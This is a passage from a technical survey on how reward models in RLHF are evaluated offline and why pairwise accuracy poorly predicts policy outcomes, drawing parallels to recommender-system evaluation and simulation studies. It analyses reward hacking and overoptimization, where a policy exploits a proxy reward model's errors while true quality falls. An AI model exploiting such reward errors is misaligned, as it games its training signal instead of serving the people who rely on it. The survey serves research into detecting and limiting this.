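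The weakest assumption is that the noise is independent, because a reward model makes systematic mistakes. Gao and colleagues give answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. *Embedded Agency* calls this extremal Goodhart, where optimization pushes a system out of the range in which the correlation held.

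Overoptimization can lower true quality even when a reward model's errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues describe a reward model that scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes random errors on middling ones. True quality has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the errors have standard deviation 2 for answers with quality between −1 and 1. Answers that score above 1 have an average true quality of 0.74. The average falls to 0.57 for answers that score above 2 and 0.34 for those that score above 3. Excellent answers are rare, so most of the highest scores belong to middling answers with large positive errors.

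### Low average error does not guarantee low regret

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) states the more general result that a reward function with only small errors on its training data can still lead to high regret, meaning a large loss of true reward. A small example shows how this can happen.

Suppose one kind of bad answer makes up 1 in 10,000 of the stored answers. Its true reward is −1, but the reward model gives it 2. All other answers have true rewards close to 0, and the reward model scores them correctly. The average error is 3 × 0.0001, or 0.0003 points, and the pairwise accuracy on random pairs is at least 99.98 percent. A policy that maximizes the score without constraint still produces only this kind of bad answer.

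A KL penalty helps if it is strong enough. The best policy under a penalty of strength β multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. With the same reward model, and therefore the same pairwise accuracy, the bad answer's share rises from 0.01 percent to about 0.5 percent when β = 0.5, and to nearly 100 percent when β = 0.1.

For any fixed set of possible answers, a small enough average error guarantees low regret, because the error on any one answer can't exceed the average error divided by that answer's share of the data. But each answer's share is tiny. If a model gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of one half, the whole answer has a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. No realistic test can measure average error precisely enough to rule out a large error on any such answer.

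A more useful guarantee limits how far the policy moves. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes only that score and true reward have correlation ρ under the starting policy, and it measures distance by the chi-squared divergence, which is the mean squared importance weight minus 1. If gains are in standard deviations, the guarantee is:

true gain ≥ [gain in score − √((1 − ρ²) × chi-squared divergence)] / ρ

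The subtracted term is the most that the uncorrelated part of the score could have contributed. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same bound, in which a weaker correlation calls for a stronger penalty on distance. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), and the correlations and gains from the normal model give these results:

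| Pairwise accuracy | n | True gain if errors are pure noise | Guaranteed true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 75% | 16 | 1.25 | none |
| 90% | 4 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| 90% | 16 | 1.68 | 0.98 |

At 75 percent accuracy, best-of-16 sampling probably helps, but correlation alone doesn't guarantee that it won't do harm. The guarantee disappears as n increases because the possible damage grows faster than the score. This bound is a worst case, and a typical reward model should do better.

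### Reward variance and the speed of training

All the results so far concern the policy that optimization eventually reaches. Developers usually stop policy-gradient training early, often after a few passes over the prompts, so how fast the policy improves also matters. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of this speed.

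The simplest case is a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each possible answer. The probability of an answer is proportional to e raised to its logit. When training follows the exact gradient without a KL penalty, each logit changes at this rate:

rate of change of an answer's logit = its probability × (its score − the policy's average score)

Scores close to the policy's average therefore barely change the policy. Reward variance is the average squared difference between an answer's score and that average, taken over the answers the policy generates. In the tabular case with one prompt, the average score's growth rate can't exceed the reward variance.

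Two reward models can rank answers identically, and so have the same pairwise accuracy, but have very different reward variances. Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.9, 0 and −0.9, for a variance of 0.54. Another scores them 0.02, 0 and −0.02, for a variance of 0.00027. The second model might separate nonsense from sensible text by a wide margin but barely distinguish between sensible answers.

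Razin and colleagues prove a lower limit on training time for ordinary language models:

time to raise the average reward by a set amount ≥ constant × (reward variance)^(−1/3)

The minimum training time applies to the true reward as well as the score, with or without a KL penalty. It becomes 10 times longer when the reward variance is 1,000 times smaller, and in the three-answer example it is about 13 times longer for the second reward model. The proof shows that low reward variance keeps both the gradient and the higher derivatives small, so the policy can't leave the flat region quickly. The higher derivatives matter because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly.

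Training a policy with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues compare this model with one that scores a single good answer far above all the others and puts nearly all the others in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, the second model's accuracy is at most 0.2 percent, yet a policy trained with it reaches the target in a time roughly proportional to 1 divided by the good answer's starting probability. A more general version of the theorem covers almost any two levels of accuracy, so the slow reward model may be 90 percent accurate and the fast one 60 percent, or the reverse.

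This doesn't make inaccuracy desirable. The theorem proves that such reward models exist, not that they are common, and it compares the time to reach a modest improvement. A less accurate reward model can improve the policy faster at first and still lead to overoptimization later.

Another theorem shows that which reward model trains a policy faster can depend on the starting policy. For example, if A and B are both good answers, one reward model might give 1 to A and −1 to everything else, while another does the same for B. A policy that writes A 20 percent of the time and B once in a million has a reward variance of 0.64 with the first reward model and 0.000004 with the second, so it learns quickly from the first and hardly at all from the second. For a policy with the two probabilities swapped, the order of the reward models is reversed, even if both policies start with the same average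 true reward. A benchmark that ranks one reward model above the other without reference to a policy must therefore be wrong for one of the two policies.

The theorems comparing reward models assume tabular policies, in which learning about one answer has no effect on similar ones. All the theorems assume exact gradients and very small training steps, but real training estimates the gradient from a sample of answers. The general lower limit also contains a term for how strongly the network's outputs respond to its weights. This term could grow during training and offset a low variance, but Razin and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does not in practice.

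Multiplying the scores by 10 multiplies the variance by 100, but this kind of scaling didn't change the pattern in Razin and colleagues' preliminary tests. It would speed up training with exact gradients, but with sampled gradients it also amplifies the noise. They put all reward models on a common scale before comparing variances, because otherwise the variances would partly reflect arbitrary units.

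### Errors that slow training and errors that speed it up

Reward variance is a single number for a whole set of answers. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead examines whether each error helps or hinders policy-gradient training. In one of its examples, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and a group of bad answers have −1.

Suppose the policy starts with the invented shares in the table below and trains directly on the true reward. The average reward is −0.62. The last column applies the formula for a tabular policy.

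| Answer | True reward | Starting share | Rate of change of logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1% | 0.016 |
| Mediocre | 0.8 | 20% | 0.284 |
| Each of 79 bad answers | −1 | 1% | −0.004 |

The mediocre answer's logit grows about 17 times as fast as the best answer's because the policy writes it 20 times as often. Shares must add up to 100 percent, so the best answer's share falls from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent by the time the mediocre answer's share reaches 86 percent. The average reward is now approaching 0.8, which leaves the best answer an advantage of little more than 0.2. Multiplied by such a small share, that advantage barely changes the policy, and training stalls.

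Now suppose a reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1. The average score at the start is −0.98, and only the best answer scores above it. The best answer's share grows from the beginning and reaches one half after about 50 units of training time. At that point, the policy trained on the true reward gives the best answer about 0.02 percent. Shang and colleagues prove that the difference in training time can be arbitrarily large if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

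Pairwise accuracy moves in the opposite direction. The 81 answers form 159 pairs in which one answer is truly better. The true reward orders all of them correctly. The faulty reward model gives the mediocre answer the same score as the 79 bad ones, so it fails to order those 79 pairs and has an accuracy of 50 percent.

Shang and colleagues call such an error beneficial. An error is benign if it has little effect on training. They show that this happens when the wrong score is below the policy's average, since the answer would usually lose probability anyway, and when the policy almost never writes the answer. An error is harmful if a bad answer scores higher than the best one, which is the familiar cause of reward hacking. It is also harmful if a common bad answer gets a middling score, because the policy can then stall on that answer as it did on the mediocre one.

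The finding on rare answers is consistent with the example in which 1 bad answer in 10,000 ruined the policy, because the two assume different amounts of training. Shang and colleagues consider a fixed training time, and the probability below which an answer is too rare for an error on it to matter shrinks exponentially as that time increases. The earlier example assumed that training continues until it finds the maximum. The same rare error, with the same pairwise accuracy, may therefore be harmless in a short run but ruin the policy in a long one.

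Their proofs also assume exact gradients, one prompt at a time, and a simple policy whose logits depend linearly on fixed features of each answer. The stalling theorem further assumes that different answers have unrelated features. In a real language model, learning to write a mediocre answer may teach skills that the best answer also needs. Shang and colleagues show that such similarity between answers can prevent stalling, while features that point in opposite directions make it worse and may keep the policy from ever reaching the best answer.

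They use the categories to modify pairwise accuracy so that it does not penalize a wrong ordering if the rejected answer scores below the policy's average. Estimating that average requires sampling from the policy, so the same reward model can get different results for different policies. In their experiments, the modified accuracy usually predicted the outcome of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but still only weakly.

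### Picking from the top of a list

Best-of-n sampling involves no training for a reward model to slow down. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it, even one that could hold back policy-gradient training indefinitely. If the reward model ranks all answers correctly, the answer it scores highest among any n is the best one, whether the margin is 2 points or 0.0001.

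The guarantee covers only perfect accuracy. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) finds that with an imperfect reward model, the result of best-of-n depends on the reward model's mean squared error and on how often the starting model writes good answers. Even with a well-chosen n, best-of-n can do worse than another method would with the same reward model, and too large an n leads to overoptimization. If a single ordering mistake puts a bad answer at the top, that mistake matters more as n grows.

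Recommender engineers know this problem from rating prediction. RMSE gives every item in the test set the same weight, but a recommender shows users only the few items it ranks highest. Take a catalogue of 1,000 films in which the highest true rating is 4.5 stars. One system predicts every rating half a star too low, so it ranks the films perfectly despite an RMSE of 0.50. Another predicts 990 ratings exactly but gives 5 stars to ten films whose true rating is 2, so its top ten recommendations are all bad even though its RMSE is only 0.30.

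Top-weighted metrics such as nDCG would rank the two film systems correctly if the test set included ratings of the ten bad films. Wen and colleagues adapted nDCG and MRR to reward models by scoring five answers per prompt instead of two, but these metrics predicted the results of optimization about as well as ordinary accuracy on the same answers. The five answers predated optimization. A film catalogue stays much the same when a new recommender goes live, but policy-gradient training changes which answers the policy writes, and so which answers could score highest.

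## Simulated recommenders whose users' true preferences are known

Theory explains how an offline score can mislead, but not how often it does. To measure that, researchers need to know what users think of every item, including items no recommender has shown them. In a simulation, researchers write the users' preferences into the program, so they can check any offline metric against those preferences.

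### Offline scores under ideal conditions

Krauth, Dean and colleagues (2020), in *Do Offline Metrics Predict Online Performance in Recommender Systems?*, tested eleven recommenders in six simulated environments, using software they released as RecLab. Most environments had 1,000 users and 1,700 items. In the simplest, each item belongs to a topic, each user has a fixed liking for every topic, and a rating is the user's liking for the item's topic plus noise, kept between 1 and 5 stars. In a second environment, each recommended item makes the user a little fonder of its topic and less fond of the others, but too much of one topic in a short time bores the user and lowers the ratings. The other four describe users and items by hidden features, and one of them is fitted to real ratings from the film website MovieLens.

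Krauth and colleagues drew 100,000 user-item pairs at random, recorded the ratings, and used them to tune each recommender and compute its offline metrics, nDCG and RMSE. In each round after deployment, the recommender gave each user in a random group the item with the highest predicted rating among those the user had not yet received, collected the ratings, and retrained on all the data. This continued until it had 200,000 ratings. Two smaller environments, in which users choose from a list, had 170 users and 100 items and ran from 1,000 ratings to 2,000. The online metric was the mean rating of all recommended items.

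In all six environments, recommenders with better nDCG or RMSE tended to earn higher mean ratings. When nDCG was already high, however, improving it further raised ratings less and less. One reason is that once a recommender finds the best items, predicting their ratings more exactly changes nothing for the user. PPO results level off similarly among reward models with high benchmark scores.

This agreement is a best case because random sampling removed, by design, the selection bias found in real logs. The eleven recommenders also ranged from random guessing to an oracle that knew the true ratings. An offline metric can easily separate those two and still fail to separate two good systems, which is the comparison engineers usually need it to make.

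### Recommenders that the offline scores misjudged

In the environment with changing tastes, TopPop, a recommender that shows everyone the items with the highest average rating, had nearly the same nDCG as random guessing, but its users gave much higher ratings. Krauth and colleagues then ran the same recommenders on the same users with their tastes held fixed, and TopPop did no better than random guessing. Its higher ratings had come from changing users' tastes. Average liking for each topic began near 3 stars, and by the end of TopPop's run it was above 4.5 for two topics.

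No live platform could run that comparison, because nobody can hold real people's tastes fixed. The comparison also exposes a weakness of the online metric, since we can't tell from a mean rating whether a recommender finds what users already like or changes their tastes to match what it shows.

AutoRec, a neural network, had poor offline scores and at first did barely better than random guessing. Once it could learn from ratings of its own recommendations, it quickly caught up with the best systems, probably because these ratings correct the most damaging errors. If a recommender overrates an item, it recommends that item, receives a low rating and adjusts. A reward model that stays fixed during RLHF gets no such correction, so the policy can keep producing answers that the reward model overrates.

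CF-NADE, another neural network, had about the same nDCG as a system called LLORMA, but its ratings rose much more slowly. It did significantly better when users' tastes were frozen, so the same changes in taste that helped TopPop hurt CF-NADE. Both effects began only after the offline test was over.

The amount of training data mattered too. The offline test trained LLORMA on 80,000 ratings and held out 20,000, but the live system started with all 100,000. The extra ratings made LLORMA much better than its offline score suggested. In a separate experiment with only 1,000 initial ratings, a Bayesian recommender that had been among the best with 100,000 did worse than a simpler, related recommender.

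In the same experiment, Krauth and colleagues let the two recommenders choose some items partly by chance, to learn about more of the catalogue. This made both more accurate across all users and items. But the simpler one earned lower ratings the more it left to chance, while the Bayesian one could benefit. They ran the experiment only once per setting, so the details may not replicate, but it illustrates how better overall predictions can come with worse recommendations.

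### When the log leaves out most of what users like

In *Estimating Error and Bias in Offline Evaluation Results*, Tian and Ekstrand (2020) simulated the incomplete logs that Krauth and colleagues had avoided. Their program first assigns each user a set of liked items, then selects which of those the user buys. It logs only the purchases. They compared a perfect recommender, which suggests only items the user likes, with a list of the most popular items.

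An invented example shows how the popularity list can win. A player would enjoy 200 games that are missing from the training data, but has bought only 10 of them, which form the test set. The perfect recommender fills a list of 50 with any of the 200, so it includes 2.5 test games on average. The popularity list contains only 20 games that the player would enjoy, but 6 of them are in the test set because people tend to buy popular games. The offline test therefore scores the popularity list higher, with 6 hits against 2.5, even though it makes 20 good suggestions and the perfect recommender makes 50.

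Tian and Ekstrand adjusted their simulations to resemble real datasets, including film ratings from MovieLens and purchases on Steam, a video game store. In some versions, knowing that a user likes one item doesn't help predict whether they like another, while in others tastes come in clusters. The simulated users buy either a random selection of the items they like or mostly the popular ones. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs in which the offline test correctly put the perfect recommender ahead. Precision is the share of recommended items that appear in the test set.

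| Dataset imitated | Tastes | Purchases | Precision | Recall | MRR | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | independent | random | 100 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| Steam | independent | mostly popular | 100 | 5 | 0 | 85 |
| Steam | clustered | mostly popular | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| MovieLens | independent | mostly popular | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MovieLens | clustered | mostly popular | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |

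The version in the second row best matched the Steam data, and in that version the popularity list nearly always had higher recall and MRR. The version in the last row best matched the MovieLens data, and there the test usually got the order right. Neither version matched its dataset closely. Missing data can therefore reverse even an extreme comparison, but whether it does depends on assumptions about users' tastes that can't be settled from a log alone.

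Two later studies asked real users instead of simulating them. In *Extending MovieLens-32M to Provide New Evaluation Objectives* (Smucker and Chamani, 2025), 51 MovieLens users judged about 670 films each, most of them recommendations from 22 systems. A popularity list ranked 11th when scored on held-out ratings but 19th when scored on the users' judgments, as one would expect if the logged ratings had favoured popular films. The participants were enthusiasts who had rated 1,425 films on average, so a popularity list might suit casual viewers better.

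*On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand, 2026) used these judgments to check offline rankings of 97 recommender configurations. The judgments showed which configurations put films that users were very interested in among the top ten. The best offline design reached a Kendall's tau of 0.29, which corresponds to ordering about 65 percent of pairs correctly. The configuration that did best on users' judgments never ranked higher than 23rd offline.

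On KuaiRec, a nearly complete record of video viewing, every offline design tested tended to reverse the true order, whatever the metric or test set, with tau between −0.17 and −0.59. The setup may partly explain this, because it treated the share of a video that someone watched as a star rating and ignored the order of events.

### Recommenders that learn from their own influence

A recommender that retrains on its users' choices learns partly from its own past recommendations. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated this feedback loop with 100 users whose tastes never changed. They measured how alike two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both chose by the number either chose. Two people who each watched 10 films, 5 in common, score 5/15, or 0.33. People with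 similar tastes should make somewhat similar choices anyway, so the baseline was an ideal recommender that knew everyone's tastes.

When recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then became less alike again. When recommenders retrained every round, all of them except random recommendation made users more alike than the ideal recommender did. This extra similarity grew without a matching increase in how much users liked their choices. Users who benefited less from the recommendations tended to have become more like their nearest neighbour.

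Krauth and colleagues included a version of this simulation among their six environments, and nDCG predicted mean ratings there too. The two results are compatible because mean ratings don't measure how similar people's choices become. Chaney and colleagues also warn that offline tests on data shaped by one recommender favour similar recommenders. MovieLens, for example, recommends what people with similar ratings liked, so its data probably favour systems that work the same way.

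In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) repeated the simulation in 400 trials and again found much stronger convergence with repeated training. The original description left some details open, such as whether a new item stays in users' lists after its first appearance, so they tried many versions and chose the one whose results looked most like the original's. This makes the replication weaker evidence that such details don't matter.

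More recent simulations suggest that convergence depends on the recommender and the dataset. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) modelled Amazon shoppers and found that recommendations spread each person's purchases more evenly over products but concentrated total demand on a few. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) added listeners of the music service Last.fm and varied how often people follow recommendations, from never to always. On the Amazon data, three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the similarity between users. On Last.fm, the largest increase was about 15 percent, and one recommender slightly reduced similarity.

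The 2026 paper also revises the finding on individual variety. The more often simulated users followed recommendations, the more varied their choices were, but everyone's variety shrank over the two simulated years, whichever recommender they used. Barlacchi and colleagues therefore call the gain illusory, which may go too far. The recommender can't be the only cause of the decline, because variety also shrank among users who never followed a recommendation. These users draw 40 percent of their options from their own most frequent past choices, which could narrow their habits without any recommender. Isolating the effect of recommendations requires comparing users who follow them with users who don't, and that comparison still shows more variety with recommendations.

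### Whether simulated users behave like people

Krauth and colleagues treat a recommender's failure in simulation as strong evidence against it, but they don't treat success as a guarantee that it will work on real users. Explanations drawn from a simulation need the same caution. TopPop gained because the simulation included a rule, taken from earlier research, that exposure to a topic increases liking for it. The simulation shows what follows from that rule, but only data from real people can show whether the rule is right and how strong the effect is.

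Some newer simulators use a language model as the user instead of a written rule. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 such users only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages of recommendations, they tended to rate those genres higher and very different ones lower. This resembles the change in taste that TopPop caused, but the language model may be responding to a record of the films it was shown, or reproducing descriptions of people from its training text.

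Language models also don't reliably follow the roles they are given. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) examines simulators in which a user's activity level should determine only how long they browse. The activity level also affected which items the simulated users preferred, which distorted the satisfaction scores developers would use to compare recommenders.

The most direct way to check a simulator is to have it predict the results of past experiments. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) simulated the users of 55 past A/B tests on a food recommendation platform, using only information from before each test. Their simulator, which gives each user a daily schedule, a location and a budget, predicted the number of pages visited more accurately than earlier simulators.

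They also used the simulator to choose settings for a live recommender. The average viewing ratio was 0.521 with the original settings, 0.535 with settings chosen using nDCG and 0.589 with settings chosen using the simulator. These results support using the simulator to choose between versions of a recommender, but they don't show whether the simulated users' tastes would change over months of recommendations as real people's might.

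## Reward model experiments with a simulated human judge

Experiments on reward models often use a simulated judge, a strong reward model whose scores count as the true reward, much as recommender studies use simulated users. In most of these experiments, the judge picks the better answer in many pairs, and the researchers train other reward models, called proxies, on those choices. They measure each proxy's pairwise accuracy, which is how often it agrees with the judge on stored pairs. Then they optimize a language model against the proxy, and the judge scores the resulting answers. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the judge is usually much larger than the proxies because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

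### True reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured overoptimization this way in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their judge came from InstructGPT and had 6 billion parameters, while their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. The judge labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always choosing the one it scored higher, and a tenth of the pairs served as a test set. The labels were therefore much more consistent than those of human raters.

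With both best-of-n sampling and PPO, the true reward rose at first and later fell, although the proxy's score kept climbing. Lambert describes this as the recurring shape of RLHF runs, in which training looks healthy while other evaluations peak and decline. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and α and β are constants estimated from the data:

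best-of-n: true gain = d × (α − β × d)

PPO: true gain = d × (α − β × ln d)

In both formulas, α describes the early improvement and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, the true gain peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt. The gain returns to zero at 25 nats, but best-of-n would need about 200 billion answers per prompt to reach that point. Policy-gradient training has no comparable limit. On the PPO curve, the gain returns to zero at 7.4 times the KL divergence at which it peaks.

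Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The PPO formula also fits some methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested this fit using GPT-4's comparisons to measure quality, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

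Larger proxies had a smaller β, so policy training could continue longer before the true reward fell. More comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 learned almost nothing. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how far a policy should move, given the number of comparisons used to train its reward model.

Gao and colleagues also made an early comparison of an offline score with the outcome of optimization. They expected proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs to do equally well in best-of-1,000 sampling, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data, and found weak evidence for this. Their weakest proxies were barely better than chance, and their largest was half the size of the judge. Such a wide range makes the comparison easy, as in Krauth and colleagues' simulations.

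KL divergence was a poor way to compare optimization methods, because PPO moved much further from the initial policy than best-of-n did for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although PPO reached a higher peak in true reward. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect on true reward as stopping earlier, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and so gained less, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

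The PPO curve can also be used to estimate how much new feedback would help. If developers split the training into k equal stages and train a new reward model on new labels before each one, the formula adds β × d × ln k to the true gain. At the peak of the curve, the true gain is β × d, so four stages over the same total distance would multiply it by 1 + ln 4, or about 2.4. This estimate assumes that α and β stay the same across stages, and Gao and colleagues did not test it. It is consistent with the results from the simulated recommenders, where AutoRec recovered from a poor start once it could learn from ratings of its own recommendations.

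### Ten reward models with known label errors

These curves follow one proxy at a time. Wen and colleagues examined whether pairwise accuracy predicts which of several proxies will produce the best policy. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using the same preference pairs but flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each reward model served as the judge once, with the other nine as proxies, giving 90 judge-proxy pairs.

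They measured each proxy's agreement with the judge on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, and optimized the policy on the same benchmark's 2,733 prompts. One set of policies used best-of-1,280 sampling, and another used PPO without a KL penalty. The outcome was a quantity that Wen and colleagues call the normalised drop ratio:

normalised drop ratio = (true reward with the proxy − true reward at the start) / (true reward with the judge − true reward at the start)

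This ratio is the share of the possible gain that the proxy keeps, so higher is better, despite its name. For example, if optimizing against the judge raises a policy's score from 1.0 to 3.0, and optimizing against the proxy raises it from 1.0 to 2.5, the ratio is 1.5 / 2.0, or 0.75.

The table shows how well accuracy predicted this ratio. The Spearman correlation compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The last row is the average of 1/rank, where rank is the position of the policy that came from the most accurate proxy.

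| | Best-of-1,280 | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy's policy | 0.63 | 0.52 |

Accuracy was clearly useful. Choosing one of the nine proxies at random would give a mean reciprocal rank of 0.31, and the Kendall's tau values mean that about 83 and 73 percent of comparisons were in the right order. Wen and colleagues attribute best-of-n's better result to its staying closer to the starting policy.

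The figures are less precise than they look, because the 90 combinations come from only ten reward models and ten policies per method. In an appendix that varies the KL penalty, the Spearman correlation for PPO without a penalty is 0.48 instead of 0.61. With a moderate penalty it rises to 0.67, but the mean reciprocal rank falls from 0.52 to 0.40, so the best proxy became harder to pick even though the overall ranking became more predictable.

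The experiments also show that accuracy alone does not determine the outcome. If two reward models agree on 80 percent of the pairs, each has 80 percent accuracy when the other is the judge. Yet the share of the gain that survived was often quite different when the two swapped roles. Overoptimization also depended on the judge. When the judge was the reward model trained with no flipped labels, true reward hardly fell in best-of-n sampling with any proxy. When the judge was trained with 15 percent of the labels flipped, true reward fell noticeably with nearly all proxies, although some of them were about as accurate as those in the first case.

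Random label flips are a mild kind of error. When Wen and colleagues instead varied the amount of training data, the reward models' accuracy predicted best-of-n results much less well, possibly because the models were so similar in accuracy.

### Which pairs make a good test

How well a test predicts can depend on its prompts and answers, even when the reward models stay the same. Wen and colleagues first replaced the answers in RewardBench, which come from many models, with answers from a single model. Answers from the policy's own starting model gave a Spearman correlation of 0.65 for PPO, slightly above the 0.61 for the original answers. For best-of-n, they gave 0.64, which was lower than the 0.75 for the original answers and lower than the correlation for any of the three other models they tried.

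The quality of the answers mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one for best-of-n, and a very good answer with a middling one for PPO. PPO optimizes the policy more strongly, so the judge ranks most of its later answers highly, and a proxy's mistakes among those answers matter more.

The choice of test prompts mattered in a similar way. With best-of-n, results on mathematics had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics prompts, but only 0.24 with accuracy on coding prompts. With PPO, even accuracy on mathematics prompts barely predicted results on mathematics, with a correlation of 0.15. Best-of-n treats each prompt separately, but PPO updates one set of weights using all the prompts, so what the policy learns from one subject affects its answers in another. Rewording the test prompts also weakened the correlation more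 for PPO than for best-of-n.

More answers per prompt helped a little. Going from two answers to five raised the correlation of accuracy from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO, but these increases are within the variation between random samples of test answers. When Wen and colleagues simulated noisy raters and held the number of comparisons fixed, extra answers per prompt still helped for best-of-n, up to a point, but brought no significant benefit for PPO.

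### Reward variance and on-policy accuracy

Theory predicts that even an accurate reward model trains a policy slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues tested this with ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the judge and a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters as the starting policy. They trained five proxy reward models on pairs of answers labelled with the judge's preferences, some from the starting policy and the rest from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. They made a sixth proxy by compressing the judge's own scores into a narrow range without changing their order, which kept its accuracy at 100 percent but made the reward variance very low.

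| Reward model | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% on-policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% on-policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% on-policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No on-policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed judge | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Judge | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

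Proxies trained on more of the policy's own answers ranked such answers more accurately and gave them more widely spread scores, but their accuracy on UltraFeedback's off-policy answers mostly fell. The proxy trained on no on-policy pairs was the best of the five trained proxies by off-policy accuracy.

Razin and colleagues trained the policy with RLOO against each of the six proxies, then correlated the proxies' properties with the gain in true reward after one pass over the prompts. The first two columns below show their results. The Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line.

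| Measure | Pearson, six proxies | Spearman, six proxies | Spearman without the squeezed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.6 |
| On-policy accuracy | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.6 |
| Off-policy accuracy | −0.51 | −0.54 | −0.3 |
| Average of both accuracies | −0.40 | 0.20 | 0.7 |
| Average of reward variance and accuracy | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.7 |

Higher off-policy accuracy therefore went with smaller gains, and a combination of accuracy and reward variance predicted the gain best. However, Razin and colleagues caution that their set of reward models includes one built to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, and that accuracy can relate differently to the gain in other sets.

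The size of this effect follows from the paper's published figures. Only one order of the six proxies fits the rank correlations: the proxy trained on 50 percent on-policy pairs gave the largest gain, followed by those with 75, 100 and 25 percent, then the squeezed judge, and finally the proxy with no on-policy pairs. Removing the squeezed judge from this order gives the last column of the table. Without it, on-policy accuracy predicts the gain as well as reward variance does, because both put the five trained proxies in the same order. The experiment confirms that low variance can limit the gain from a perfectly accurate reward model. It gives no reason to prefer variance to on-policy accuracy for ordinary reward models, and five proxies would be too few to settle that question anyway. The warning about off-policy accuracy still holds in a weaker form.

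This seems to conflict with Wen and colleagues' finding that testing on the policy's own answers helps little. The results probably differ because Wen and colleagues' ten reward models were all trained on the same answers. Flipped labels should make a reward model worse on every kind of answer, so the damage shows up on almost any test set. Razin and colleagues' proxies were trained on different answers, so a proxy's accuracy on one kind of answer is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

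In the first couple of training passes, training on one of the proxies improved the true reward faster than training on the judge's own scores. Later, the gains from proxies could reverse, and they levelled off sooner than the gains from the judge's scores.

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with four public reward models and several starting policies, and the best reward model depended on the starting policy. The model with the lowest RewardBench score produced the highest reward variance for every policy. Training against it produced the largest increase in the reward it assigned, but the true reward did not increase as much because the model was too inaccurate.

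### Counting only the harmful mistakes

Shang and colleagues ran a larger test, with 13 public reward models and four language models. ArmoRM was again the judge, the prompts came from UltraFeedback, and each of the 52 combinations got three training runs with RLOO. They compared ordinary accuracy with their modified version, called harm-aware accuracy:

harm-aware accuracy = share of test examples in which every rejected answer scores below max(score of the chosen answer, policy's average score)

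The reward model computes all of these scores, and the policy's average comes from ten sampled answers to the same prompt. Suppose the average is 0.5 and the reward model gives the chosen answer 0.1 and the rejected answer 0.3. Ordinary accuracy counts this as a mistake, but harm-aware accuracy does not, because 0.3 is below the policy's average. If the rejected answer scored 0.8, both measures would count a mistake.

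The next table is calculated from the gains and accuracies that Shang and colleagues published for each reward model. It shows Spearman correlations with the gain in true reward, rounded to one decimal. All are below 0.4 before rounding. The last three columns give the largest gain from any of the 13 reward models and the gain from the reward model with the highest accuracy of each kind.

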